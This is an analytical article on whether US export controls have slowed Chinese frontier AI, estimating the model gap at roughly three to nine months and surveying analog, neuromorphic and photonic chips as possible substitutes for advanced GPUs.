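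Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to only 141,000 H100e by early 2028, but China can spread its computing power across several sites. Smaller sites can train separate models and serve users almost as well as one large site. The gap between the largest sites matters most if the next generation of models needs a single enormous cluster.

### The gap between models

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about three to nine months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match scores proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier. Epoch AI, using its own combined index of capabilities, found an average lag of four months from January 2026 onward.

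The lag is longer on some kinds of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI data note from October 2026, found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. In *America and China*, published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts the overall American lead at six to nine months.

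All these comparisons use models that the public can try. American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. If they typically wait three months before selling a model and Chinese laboratories release theirs at once, the true gap is three months longer than the measured one. The comparisons could also overstate the gap, because not every Chinese company releases the weights of its best model.

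The gap between open and closed models is also a poor proxy for the gap between China and the United States. On Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi. Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, so a lag of half a year can come from something other than an embargo, such as how much a company chooses to spend on a model it will give away.

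### How a sevenfold gap can amount to months

It seems odd that a country with a seventh of the computing power should be only a few months behind. Much of the puzzle disappears once the compute ratio is converted into time. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Suppose that better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, so that the effective total grows 12-fold. A follower with the same algorithms but g times less compute is then behind by

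lag in years = ln(g) / ln(12)

For g = 7, the formula gives 0.78 years, or about nine months, near the top of the range of estimates. The threefold figure is an assumption, and the formula also assumes that each country puts the same share of its stock into training. Even so, the formula shows why a large gap in chips need not mean a long delay. Rhodium Group's strict scenario, which raises the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12, would add only a little over three months. The same change would add six months if algorithms stopped improving.

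A national ratio also counts many chips that aren't used for training. ChinaTalk's 2.7 million H100e would make 135 clusters, each big enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. But many companies hold the chips and use a lot of them to serve customers. A single laboratory can still gather enough for a large run, though this leaves it fewer chips for experiments and users.

Followers also have an easier job because they can skip most of the failed experiments that led to a method they know works. They can use distillation, in which a model learns from thousands or millions of solutions written by a stronger one, at a fraction of the cost of finding them itself. American agencies have accused six Chinese AI companies of training on American models, but *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026, Fortune) reports that analysts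 do not think this is the only explanation for the short gap. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) puts more weight on copying. To the extent that Fedasiuk is right, the gap is weak evidence of how well Chinese laboratories would do at the frontier alone, and chip controls cannot stop them from copying.

Export rules also take time to have an effect. Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. A model released in 2026 reflects chips that its developer bought or rented in earlier years. The controls on HBM date from December 2024, and the stockpile that softened their effect lasted into 2026. The restriction on rentals is weeks old. Most of the models that outsiders have compared come from a period when the embargo was leaking badly.

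### Did the controls slow frontier AI?

People who say the controls work point mostly to hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects the gap in peak speed between the two companies' best chips to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the controls' real aim is to limit China's AI compute, so growth in the Chinese chip industry does not in itself mean they have failed. Chinese developers' behaviour also supports the view that the controls work. They pay smugglers a premium, rent computing power abroad and return to Nvidia when Huawei's Ascend chips prove inadequate, which they would not do if domestic chips were nearly as good. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng,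 told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo rather than money.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the scarcity caused by chip controls encouraged Chinese developers to build efficient open models, which developers around the world have adopted, and gave Chinese chips customers they would not otherwise have had. By late 2025 those chips were running popular models and starting to train new ones. The embargo also made Chinese laboratories work on Huawei's software, which Huawei could not have made them do itself.

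Most of the people making these arguments have a commercial interest in them. Nvidia loses Chinese sales to the controls, and Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing open models. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, competes with the Chinese laboratories they would hurt. Huawei has reason to publish optimistic roadmaps, and Chinese developers have reason to say they trained a model cheaply or on domestic chips. Evidence that these companies reveal against their own interest, such as DeepSeek's return to Nvidia, and estimates from outsiders, such as satellite analysts, deserve the most weight.

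The next two years should distinguish the two cases better than the last four did. Parekh (2026), a technology commentator, describes in his newsletter *AI* how Washington and the American laboratories acted against smuggling, rental and distillation at once in November 2026. He thinks the American lead is growing from between three and six months to nine months. Released models cannot be used to test this yet, since they predate the change. If a lack of compute is holding Chinese laboratories back, their lag on private benchmarks should grow during 2027, and Chinese companies should ration access or raise prices. If the lag stays at three to six months while those routes are closed, the controls are doing little to hold back China's best models. A frontier-level model that a Chinese company verifiably trained on domestic chips alone would also be strong evidence against the controls' effectiveness.

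The controls have probably slowed China's frontier AI by a matter of months. They have had a greater effect on the amount of computing available to Chinese laboratories, which limits how many experiments they can run and how many users they can serve. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, but low prices and a smaller market for paid software could explain much of that gap. The size of the delay is also uncertain because no one can know how Chinese laboratories would have done with unlimited Nvidia chips. They might have matched American models, or trailed them by half a year, as Amazon's laboratory does.

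### Near substitutes everywhere

The chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent are the same ones the embargo covers. Huawei's Ascend is a close substitute for those chips, and the slower memory Huawei uses when it runs out of HBM is a close substitute for HBM. Companies also get more out of the chips they have by building larger systems and leaner models. None of the methods that supply computing power in volume relies on photonic, analog or new-material processors.

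Huawei plans to get around the lithography limit while still using digital silicon chips. It intends to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors over the same area without shrinking them. The first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked processors two years earlier.

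## Analog and brain-inspired chips

Analog chips compute with currents or other continuous quantities, so they would be a far substitute, unlike Huawei's stacked chips. They could interest an embargoed country because they can do arithmetic where they store a model's weights, which reduces the need for the high-bandwidth memory that China lacks, and because factories can make some of them on old manufacturing processes. Their main weakness is imprecision, and correcting it uses up much of the energy they save.

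### Multiplying with currents

Most analog AI chips use in-memory computing. The chip has a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell acts as a small resistor. Engineers can set its conductance, or how easily current flows through it, and the cell keeps that value. In resistive memory, voltage pulses change the conductance of a thin oxide film. Phase-change memory switches a speck of material between a glassy and a crystalline state, and flash memory traps charge in a transistor.

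The grid multiplies a table of weights by a list of inputs in four steps.

1. Before the chip goes into use, engineers program each cell so that its conductance G_ij is proportional to the weight in row i and column j.
2. The chip turns each input number into a voltage V_i and applies it to row i.
3. Each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times its voltage (Ohm's law).
4. The currents from all the cells in a column flow into one wire, where they add up to I_j = Σ G_ij V_i. An analog-to-digital converter at the end of the wire turns the total back into a number.

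Suppose a column has three cells of 10, 20 and 30 microsiemens, and their rows receive 0.1, 0.2 and 0 volts. The cell currents are 1, 4 and 0 microamps, and the column's wire carries their sum, 5 microamps. The column has done three multiply-accumulates (MACs) at once, and the other columns do theirs at the same time. To represent a negative weight, designers use a pair of cells and subtract one current from the other.

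Resistive, phase-change and flash arrays keep a model's weights in place, so the chip avoids the repeated fetching from outside memory that limits conventional chips. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) reports that system studies project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 data-centre chip, for models small enough to fit on the arrays.

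A digital multiplier needs many transistors, whereas a resistive cell multiplies with one transistor and one resistor built into the wiring above the transistor. Older manufacturing processes are therefore more useful for analog chips than for digital ones. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, used a commercial 40-nanometre process, well outside what US rules treat as advanced. But the converters and the digital circuits around the array still benefit from newer processes. Jia, Ozatay and colleagues (2021), in *A Programmable Neural-Network Inference Accelerator Based on Scalable In-Memory Computing*, built their chip at 16 nanometres and listed moving to advanced nodes as one of the challenges of staying ahead of digital designs. Smaller transistors can also hurt the analog part. *Fundamental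 Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (2020) derives an upper limit on the accuracy of such arrays, which falls as transistors shrink for one common type of circuit.

### Noise and the cost of a precise reading

A digital circuit reads each voltage as 0 or 1 and so ignores small errors, but in an analog array every error goes into the sum. A cell's conductance rarely matches the intended value exactly, and no two cells behave quite alike. Their current also fluctuates between readings, and their conductance drifts over time. A few unusually large weights make these errors worse, because the largest weight must fit within the cells' range, which leaves only a small part of that range for the others.

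The converter adds an error of its own, since it has to round. A converter with B bits divides its range into 2^B steps of size Δ. A sine wave that fills the range has an average strength (root mean square) of 2^B × Δ/(2√2). The rounding error lies anywhere between −Δ/2 and +Δ/2 and has an average strength of Δ/√12. Dividing the first by the second gives 2^B × √1.5, which in decibels is

SNR(dB) = 6.02B + 1.76

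Man's *Quantization Noise*, a tutorial from the chipmaker Analog Devices, derives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of an ideal converter. The ratio is about 50 decibels at 8 bits, and each further bit adds 6 decibels by halving the error.

When heat is the main source of noise, halving the error takes four times the energy. Thermal motion of electrons puts a random voltage on a capacitor, and the average square of that voltage is kT/C, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C the capacitance. Halving the random voltage therefore requires four times the capacitance, and the energy needed to charge the capacitor rises in proportion. Kavishwar and Shanbhag (2025), in *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing*, found that analog-to-digital converters use up to 60% of the energy in leading analog in-memory chips.

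Reading an array without losing any information would take a very precise converter. In an example from *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026), a column of 256 cells with 5 bits each needs 13 bits to distinguish every possible sum. Going from 8 bits to 13 would multiply the converter's energy by 4⁵, or about 1,000. Designers therefore use converters of perhaps 4 to 8 bits and accept the rounding.

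They can also spread the energy used by each reading over more cells. Suppose a converter uses 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per reading. The energy per MAC, in femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule), is then as follows.

| Rows in the array | If the same converter is always good enough | If every fourfold increase in rows needs one more bit |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 31 | 31 |
| 256 | 7.8 | 31 |
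| 1,024 | 2.0 | 31 |

The last column is closer to what happens when designers want the same accuracy. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026) explain why in *SMART-AIMC*. If a column adds up h unrelated products, the largest possible sum grows in proportion to h, but the typical variation grows only as √h. With four times as many rows, the sums therefore fill half as much of the converter's range, and the converter needs another bit to resolve them equally well. When thermal noise is the limit, a converter with that extra bit uses four times the energy, which cancels the saving from the larger array. At lower precision an extra bit takes less energy, so larger arrays still help somewhat.

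Wires also limit array size, because voltage drops along a wire and the cells at the far end receive less than they should. If a model's table of weights is larger than one array, designers split it over several, and each array adds rounding error when it converts its partial sum to a digital value.

Jia and colleagues measured an array with 1,152 rows and 8-bit converters. It uses 19 picojoules to add up 1,152 products of 4-bit numbers, or about 17 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate operation. Buffers and digital circuits beside the array use about 13 picojoules more. The design uses ordinary digital memory cells with tiny metal capacitors, which are much less noisy than resistive cells. However, this type of memory loses its contents without power and takes up more room, so the chip has to reload weights for any model that does not fit.

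Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, calculates that 4-bit analog arithmetic could use less than 10 femtojoules per operation, and concludes that analog computing can beat digital where low precision is enough. An older model from Nvidia, in *Analog/Mixed-Signal Hardware Error Modeling*, predicts that an image-recognition network needs at least 300 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate operation to lose less than 0.4% of its accuracy. Murmann's figure is a limit for the array, while Nvidia's is an estimate of the energy needed for the accuracy a user would want. Most of the disagreement about analog chips is about how much precision a model needs.

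### Why training is harder than inference

Inference means running a finished model, so engineers can program the cells once and then mostly read them. Training changes the weights constantly. If a cell has 16 levels, one level is about 7% of its range, so the cell cannot register a training update of 0.01%. The chip would have to add up about 670 such updates in digital memory before writing to the cell once.

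Writing also wears cells out. Ordinary flash survives between a few thousand and a hundred thousand rewrites, fewer than the number of steps in many training runs. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez et al., 2026) lists further problems with resistive memory. Its conductance changes unevenly, so a pulse in one direction doesn't undo a pulse in the other, and frequent writing takes a lot of energy and time. Backpropagation, the standard training method, sends error signals backwards through the network, and device flaws distort them. Computing part of this digitally reduces the distortion but requires converters between every pair of layers.

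Some researchers want to replace backpropagation. In equilibrium propagation, the circuit settles once with its outputs free and once with them nudged towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to how the voltage across its own cell differed between the two, so no error signal has to travel through the network. Others train only a little on the analog chip. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, keep a language model's original weights fixed and train a small extra set, accumulating small updates until they are large enough to write. They tested this fine-tuning method at a modest scale, on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

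A developer can instead train a model on digital chips and copy it to analog ones. But each analog chip has its own errors, so Ulmann and colleagues expect the model to need at least some fine-tuning on the system that will run it, and recalibration as the cells drift. A company that serves millions of users would have to do this for thousands of chips. The effort could still be worthwhile, since Ulmann and colleagues estimate that inference can account for more than 90% of the energy and cost of a widely used model.

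### What analog chips have done so far

*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares several chips that have been built and measured. The energy figures below are calculated from that comparison and cover only the arrays and their converters.

| Chip | Process and memory | Weights stored | Energy per MAC | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic, 2022 | 40 nm, flash | 80 million | 385 fJ | Recognising body poses |
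| IBM speech chip, 2023 | 14 nm, phase-change | 9 million | 100 fJ | Speech recognition |
| IBM HERMES, 2023 | 14 nm, phase-change | 4 million | 205 fJ | Image recognition |
| Resistive chip, 2025 | 65 nm, resistive | 66,000 | 97 fJ | Handwritten digits |
| IBM and Micron, 2026 | 14 nm, stacked flash | 25 million | 476 fJ | Image recognition |

These chips use 8-bit inputs and weights of roughly 3-bit quality. An H100 drawing its full 700 watts uses about 700 femtojoules per MAC on 8-bit numbers, counting the energy used by the whole chip. The best analog arrays are therefore about seven times more efficient than this 2022 GPU, and the newest is only one and a half times more efficient. The analog figures exclude the digital circuits that a complete product needs. The speech chip had none of these circuits, as Ambrogio and colleagues acknowledge in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient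 speech recognition and transcription* (2023). Running a model of 45 million weights took five such chips, with more than 140 million memory devices. A 2024 review, *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing*, reports a more modest advantage for the resistive chip NeuRRAM, which used 2.3 times less energy than its digital counterparts.

IBM and Micron's new chip matters more for its capacity than for its efficiency. Engineers bonded a logic chip to a wafer of stacked flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, and stored about 5 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion weights, would fit on about two standard wafers, compared with about 140 at the density of IBM's 2023 speech chip. The chip can use only one layer of the flash stack at a time, or one forty-eighth of the weights it holds, so it is much better at storing a model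 than at speeding one up. On a test with ten kinds of image, it scored 95.96%, against 96.39% for the same network in software. With 100 kinds of image, the gap grew to more than three percentage points. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded the work, which was not prompted by an embargo.

Analog chips also compete with digital chips that put memory close to the arithmetic. IBM's NorthPole does this without any analog-to-digital converters. Peddie, in *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?*, credits it with 25 times the energy efficiency of a comparable GPU on image recognition, though he wrongly lists it as analog. Nvidia now sells a digital chip, based on Groq's technology, that holds 500 megabytes of weights in fast on-chip memory. A country that wants to reduce data movement can choose such a design and avoid the precision problem of analog chips.

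### Language models on analog hardware

Work on running language models on analog chips in 2026 has mostly been simulation. Karfakis and Gupta simulated resistive arrays with 6-bit converters, one day after programming. Microsoft's Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, fell from 74.4% to 27.0% on their benchmarks. They raised the score to 72.2% by changing how the arrays represent the model. They subtracted the average input, which the chip can handle digitally, and mixed the weights and outputs so that no single value stood out, then used digital circuits to undo the mixing. The method needs no retraining, so it removes one of the more demanding steps in moving a model to analog hardware, provided real chips behave like the simulated ones.

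*ROMER* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses noise levels measured on a real analog chip to study mixture-of-experts models, the design that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories favour. Noise changes which sub-networks these models choose for each word, so a few sub-networks end up with most of the work and the others go unused. On a set of hard science questions, the score of a DeepSeek model with 16 billion weights dropped from 47.1% to 41.5% with the chip at 25°C and to 36.8% at 80°C, a plausible temperature for a busy processor. The paper's correction raised the scores to 45.0% and 43.2% respectively.

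Even when an analog chip preserves a model's accuracy, it saves energy on only part of the model. In the attention step, language models multiply two lists of numbers that both change with every word. Slow-writing cells cannot be updated fast enough for this, so Karfakis and Gupta leave attention to digital circuits. Chen and colleagues estimate that analog arrays could use about seven times less energy than 8-bit digital arithmetic on the fixed-weight layers, with almost no loss of accuracy. If those layers took 70% of the energy, the whole model would use 2.5 times less. The comparison also favors analog hardware, because leading digital chips already run models with 4-bit numbers. Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025), in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, propose extending the saving to attention with gain cells, a type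 of memory that a chip can rewrite quickly.

### Peking University's matrix solver

The Chinese analog result that drew the most press attention is a chip that solves matrix equations, finding x in Ax = b when A and b are known. Zuo and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, described it in October 2025. They wired an array of resistive cells to amplifiers in a loop, so that the voltages settle directly at the answer. One pass is quick but inaccurate, with an average error of about 19% in one test, so the system refines the answer in rounds. A second, larger chip multiplies the rough answer by A to find how far off it is, and the first chip solves for a correction. Each round adds about three bits of precision.

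Each cell stores only 3 bits, so the team cut each high-precision number into 3-bit slices and spread the slices over several arrays. With 12-bit numbers and a four-by-four table, three rounds took 288 low-precision multiplications.

The team's solving circuit has an 8 × 8 array of cells, and its multiplying chip stores one megabit. The team inverted a 16 × 16 table to 24-bit precision in ten rounds by dividing it into blocks. It also decoded simulated radio signals for a base station with 128 antennas as accurately as a 32-bit digital processor. Measured settling times were about 120 nanoseconds for the solving circuit and 60 for multiplication.

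The claimed thousandfold speed advantage is a projection. The South China Morning Post reported that the device could, "with future improvements", run 1,000 times faster than top digital processors such as the H100. The paper compares the device with a single core of an H100, which has more than 14,000. The projection also assumes much faster amplifiers and arrays of 128 × 128 cells, which the team has not built. At the measured speeds, arrays of 32 × 32 cells, also not yet built, are projected to be about ten times faster than one core on problems of that size. Many solvers could work side by side, as GPU cores do, but nobody has shown a complete chip of them.

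The result improves analog precision, and it came from a commercial process that Chinese factories could use without advanced tools. It has little direct relevance to frontier AI because running a language model takes enormous numbers of multiplications but doesn't require solving matrix equations. Solving them could help only with some less common training methods.

### Chips that compute with pulses

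Neuromorphic chips are modeled on the brain, and most of the large ones are digital. Each artificial neuron adds up the pulses it receives and sends out a pulse when the total passes a threshold. A pulse is either present or absent, so the chip adds a stored weight when one arrives and does no multiplication. Neurons that receive no pulses use almost no energy. If 5% of the neurons fire at any moment, the chip does about a twentieth of the additions it would if all of them fired, which saves energy in a sensor that waits for a sound or a movement.

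Language models don't produce such sparse activity. Most of their numbers are nonzero at every step, and a neuron that encodes an 8-bit value as a number of pulses may have to send up to 255. Peddie, an industry analyst, writes that no neuromorphic chip runs a model of the GPT or Llama class efficiently, whereas Groq's digital chips serve Llama at more than 1,300 tokens a second.

The biggest brain-inspired systems are large mainly in neuron count. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, 1.15 billion artificial neurons and a maximum power of 2.6 kilowatts. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, from August 2025, has 960 chips and more than 2 billion neurons, and draws about 2 kilowatts, as much as three H100s. The university said it had run a model based on DeepSeek's, but the neuron count doesn't show how fast the model ran or how good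 its answers were. Early work on Loihi 2 gives a better idea of the scale. Researchers adapted a language model that avoids matrix multiplication and has 370 million weights, while DeepSeek's V3 has about 1,800 times as many. In preliminary tests, the adapted model ran up to three times as fast as a conventional model on a small GPU and used half the energy.

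## Photonic chips that compute with light

A photonic processor computes the same weighted sums as an analog memory array, but with light instead of electric current. Its optical parts are hundreds of nanometres across or larger, so factories can make them without the most advanced tools. Some prominent Chinese economists have promoted photonic chips as a way around American export controls. One Chinese chip that news reports described as thousands of times faster than a GPU only sorted pictures into three categories. Newer photonic processors are larger and more general, but they still do much less arithmetic than an ordinary GPU and need electronics for almost everything else.

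### How light multiplies

The simplest designs use brightness.

1. Electronic circuits set the brightness of each beam in proportion to one input number.
2. Each beam passes through a modulator, a component that lets an adjustable fraction of the light through. That fraction is the weight.
3. All the beams for one output fall on a photodetector, which produces a current in proportion to the total light it receives.
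4. An analog-to-digital converter turns the current back into a number.

Suppose beams of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 milliwatts pass through modulators that transmit 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5 of their light, respectively. The detector receives 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9 milliwatts, the sum of the three products. Designers handle negative weights as they do in analog arrays, by subtracting one current from another.

Other designs use phase, the position of a light wave within its cycle. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and rejoins the halves. A delay of φ sends a share cos²(φ/2) of the light through one of the two exits, which is all of it at 0°, half at 90° and none at 180°. A mesh of about N² interferometers can multiply a list of N numbers by any N × N table. Yichen Shen published an early demonstration of deep learning with light in 2017 and founded the Shanghai company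 Lightelligence the same year, according to KrASIA's *Lightelligence nears Hong Kong IPO with optical AI infrastructure push*.

Interferometer meshes are easy to reprogram but take up a lot of room. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a review by Lightelligence staff, compares them with more specialised designs. Microrings, tiny loops that each pick out one colour of light, are compact and let one channel carry many inputs in different colours, but small temperature changes disturb them. Diffractive chips send light through patterned masks that mix it as it spreads. They use very little power, but a mask etched for one task is hard to adapt to another.

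All these designs are appealing because light does the whole multiplication in one trip across the chip. Light travels through a silicon channel at about a quarter of its speed in a vacuum, so it crosses 15 millimetres in 0.2 nanoseconds. *Building What Comes Next*, from the American company Lightmatter, gives the same figure for one multiplication by a whole table of numbers. A short delay matters a great deal to a radar or a self-driving car. Frontier AI depends more on how many multiplications a chip finishes per second, which also depends on how many the chip can do at once and how quickly electronics can feed it data.

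Optical interconnects use light only to carry data between electronic chips. A link converts one chip's electrical signals to light, sends the light down a fibre and converts it back at the next chip. People call both these devices and processors that compute with light "photonic chips", but a cluster with optical links, such as Huawei's CloudMatrix, is still a cluster of conventional AI chips.

### Why the electronics stay

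Optical components are much larger than electronic ones. Lightmatter's 2025 processor has four optical cores, each of which multiplies by a 128 × 128 table of weights. Each core measures 14 by 25 millimetres (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*), so it holds about 47 weights per square millimetre, compared with 5 million on IBM and Micron's flash chip. At Lightmatter's density, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek's V3 would need about 14,000 square metres of chips, the area of two football pitches.

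A photonic processor can hold only a tiny part of a large model and must keep loading the rest from electronic memory. The four cores in Lightmatter's processor together hold 65,536 weights. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion weights for each word, so the processor would have to reload its cores more than 560,000 times per word. Unlike analog memory arrays, which largely avoid this traffic, a large system of photonic cores would need the same high-bandwidth memory that China is short of.

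Nobody has a practical optical memory that could replace ordinary memory chips. In Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, chief executive Nick Harris calls a scalable replacement an unresolved challenge. Phase-change materials, which IBM also uses in its analog chips, can store an optical weight without power, but they switch slowly and wear out. The heat from programming one cell can also disturb its neighbours, according to Zhou and Dong's *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence* (2026).

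Most interferometers and microrings today hold their settings with small heaters, which draw power even when the chip is idle. A heater takes roughly ten microseconds to settle. A core that makes a billion passes a second could make 10,000 passes in that time, so it must use each set of weights on thousands of inputs for the wait to become unimportant.

Faster electrical modulators shorten the time it takes to load weights but still need a signal for every weight. Loading a 128 × 128 table of weights takes 16,384 digital-to-analog conversions, and each pass after that takes another 256 conversions, for 128 inputs and 128 outputs. A chip that uses the table for 1,000 passes makes about one conversion for every 60 multiplications, but a chip that uses it only once makes more conversions than multiplications.

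The attention step of transformers, the design behind most language models, is a serious problem for photonic chips, as it is for analog cells that are slow to write. Each conversation has its own table, computed from its earlier words, and the table grows with each new word, so the chip can seldom reuse it. *What is next for LLMs?* (2025) surveys proposed workarounds, and Lightmatter has run small transformers on photonic hardware. The problem makes transformers slower and less energy-efficient to run on these chips, but doesn't rule them out.

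Light also fades on its way through the chip. If, for example, each interferometer loses 0.1 decibels, about 2% of the light, then about 5% of the light is left after a beam crosses 128 of them in a row. In a mesh twice as wide, only 0.3% is left, so the laser has to be 19 times as strong to compensate. Designs that use brightness avoid such long chains, but they have to split each beam among many outputs, which also dims it.

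Amplifiers can restore the light but add noise. In *Temporally plastic photonic processor for real-time adaptive computing* (2026), noise limits a signal to 17 or 18 trips through the chip. A large language model has dozens of layers, so designers would have to convert the signal back into digital numbers partway through. Most do it after every layer.

Photonic chips have another reason to convert light into electronic signals. Neural networks place a nonlinear step between multiplications, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without it, two layers would amount to one, because multiplying by one table and then another gives the same result as multiplying once by their product. Electronic circuits do this step easily. Light beams normally pass through each other unchanged, so an optical version needs a material that responds to the light.

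Zhou and Dong review the candidates. Silicon's heating effects are slow, and its faster effect is so weak that it needs intense light. Lithium niobate, a crystal that changes how it bends light when a voltage is applied, is stable, but its components are millimetres long. Components made from special polymers can be much smaller, but the polymers are hard to make and tolerate heat poorly. Atom-thin materials are difficult to grow evenly over a whole wafer. A detector wired directly to a modulator works on an ordinary silicon chip, and *Nonlinear optoelectronic engine drives monolithic integrated photonic computing* (Zhu and Zhu, 2025) describes a compact version. It still turns light into electricity and back, which limits its speed.

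### The ceiling on a free multiplier

Matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of the operations in running a neural network, according to CSIS's *Controlling Light*, a think-tank analysis of photonics and the chip controls. But most of the energy and time can go to other things, chiefly moving data, so a chip that used no energy for multiplication would not necessarily cut total energy use by 90%.

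Let f be the share of a system's energy that goes on multiplication, and let s be the factor by which a new chip cuts that part. The whole system then improves by

gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If multiplication becomes free, s is infinite and the gain is 1/(1 − f). The same formula works for time.

| Share spent on multiplication (f) | Gain if multiplication costs a tenth | Gain if multiplication is free |
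|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

Harris writes that memory access and data movement now take at least as much energy and time as the computation itself. That puts f at 50% or below and limits the gain from any optical multiplier to about twofold. Lightmatter sells optical interconnects, so it has a commercial reason to stress the energy and time spent moving data, but the claim also weakens the case for its own processor. The share f is higher when a model reads a long prompt than when it writes its answer.

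Optical multipliers use energy too, and Zhou and Dong warn that repeated conversion between light and electricity can cancel what the light saves. If multiplication takes half of a conventional system's energy, and lasers and converters add back 20% of the original total, the efficiency gain drops from 2 to 1/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 1.4. At the pace that Sastry and colleagues report, conventional chips improve by that much in a little over a year. Even if the optical multiplier used no energy, improving the whole system a thousandfold would require multiplication to account for 99.9% of the original energy use.

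### Where "3,000 times faster" came from

The reports of speeds thousands of times those of a GPU go back to ACCEL, a chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing. *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (Chen, Nazhamaiti et al., 2023) describes how it recognises an image. Light from the image passes through one or two glass plates etched with a fine pattern, which mixes the light in a way set by training. The light then falls on a 32 × 32 grid of photodiodes (light detectors). A memory bit beside each photodiode connects it to either a positive or a negative wire, giving it a weight of +1 or −1. The voltage difference between the wires is the score for one category. The chip repeats this for each category and picks the highest score.

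SMIC made ACCEL's electronic part on a 180-nanometre process, which is more than two decades old. In the hardest still-image test, which involved telling sorrel horses, ambulances and wardrobes apart, ACCEL got 82% right, compared with 85.3% for LeNet-5, a digital network from the 1990s.

ACCEL took 72 nanoseconds and used 4.38 nanojoules per image. A similarly accurate network on an Nvidia A100 GPU took 0.26 milliseconds and used 18.5 millijoules. By these figures, the GPU took about 3,600 times as long and used about 4 million times as much energy, and the press reported roughly these ratios.

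The A100 was processing one image at a time and was almost entirely idle. A LeNet network that matches ACCEL's accuracy needs about 22 million operations per image. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a fully busy one would finish the arithmetic in about 70 nanoseconds, nearly the same time as ACCEL. Almost all of the 0.26 milliseconds must have gone on starting the job and moving data. Anyone with a lot of images to sort would have the GPU process thousands together, which spreads that overhead across them. By the same reasoning, ACCEL's energy advantage would shrink from millions of times to several thousand times.

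That is still a very large saving for suitable tasks. A camera receives its input as light anyway, and ACCEL can classify the image before any circuit digitises it. In another test, lit by a phone flashlight, it correctly identified the direction of moving vehicles in 85 of 100 samples. But its glass plates are fixed, it can distinguish at most 16 categories, and its input has to be an image. Chen and colleagues suggest building bigger networks by chaining several ACCELs together, with electronics turning the signal back into light between them.

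ACCEL's speed is also hard to state in operations per second. If every interaction between the pixels of its glass plates counts as an operation, it does about 4,550 trillion a second, more than four times an H100's 16-bit rate. If the count is instead the number of operations LeNet would need to match ACCEL's accuracy, the rate is 301 trillion a second. Chen and colleagues publish both figures, which differ by a factor of 15.

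### PACE and Lightmatter's processor

In April 2025 the journal Nature published papers on two larger photonic processors, one from Lightelligence and one from Lightmatter.

Lightelligence's chip, PACE, dates from 2021. It has more than 16,000 optical components and a 28-nanometre electronic control chip, and it multiplies by a 64 × 64 table. Its task is the Ising problem, a puzzle from physics. Each of 64 items takes the value +1 or −1, each pair has a coupling J that makes it better for the two to agree or to differ, and the aim is to choose the values sᵢ that minimise

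E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Many problems in scheduling and logistics take this form. PACE encodes each of the 64 values as light or dark, multiplies them by the couplings, and compares each result with a threshold to get new values. It repeats this with the new values until they stop changing. Each round takes about three nanoseconds. The operators deliberately add some noise, which helps the system escape from answers that are good but not the best.

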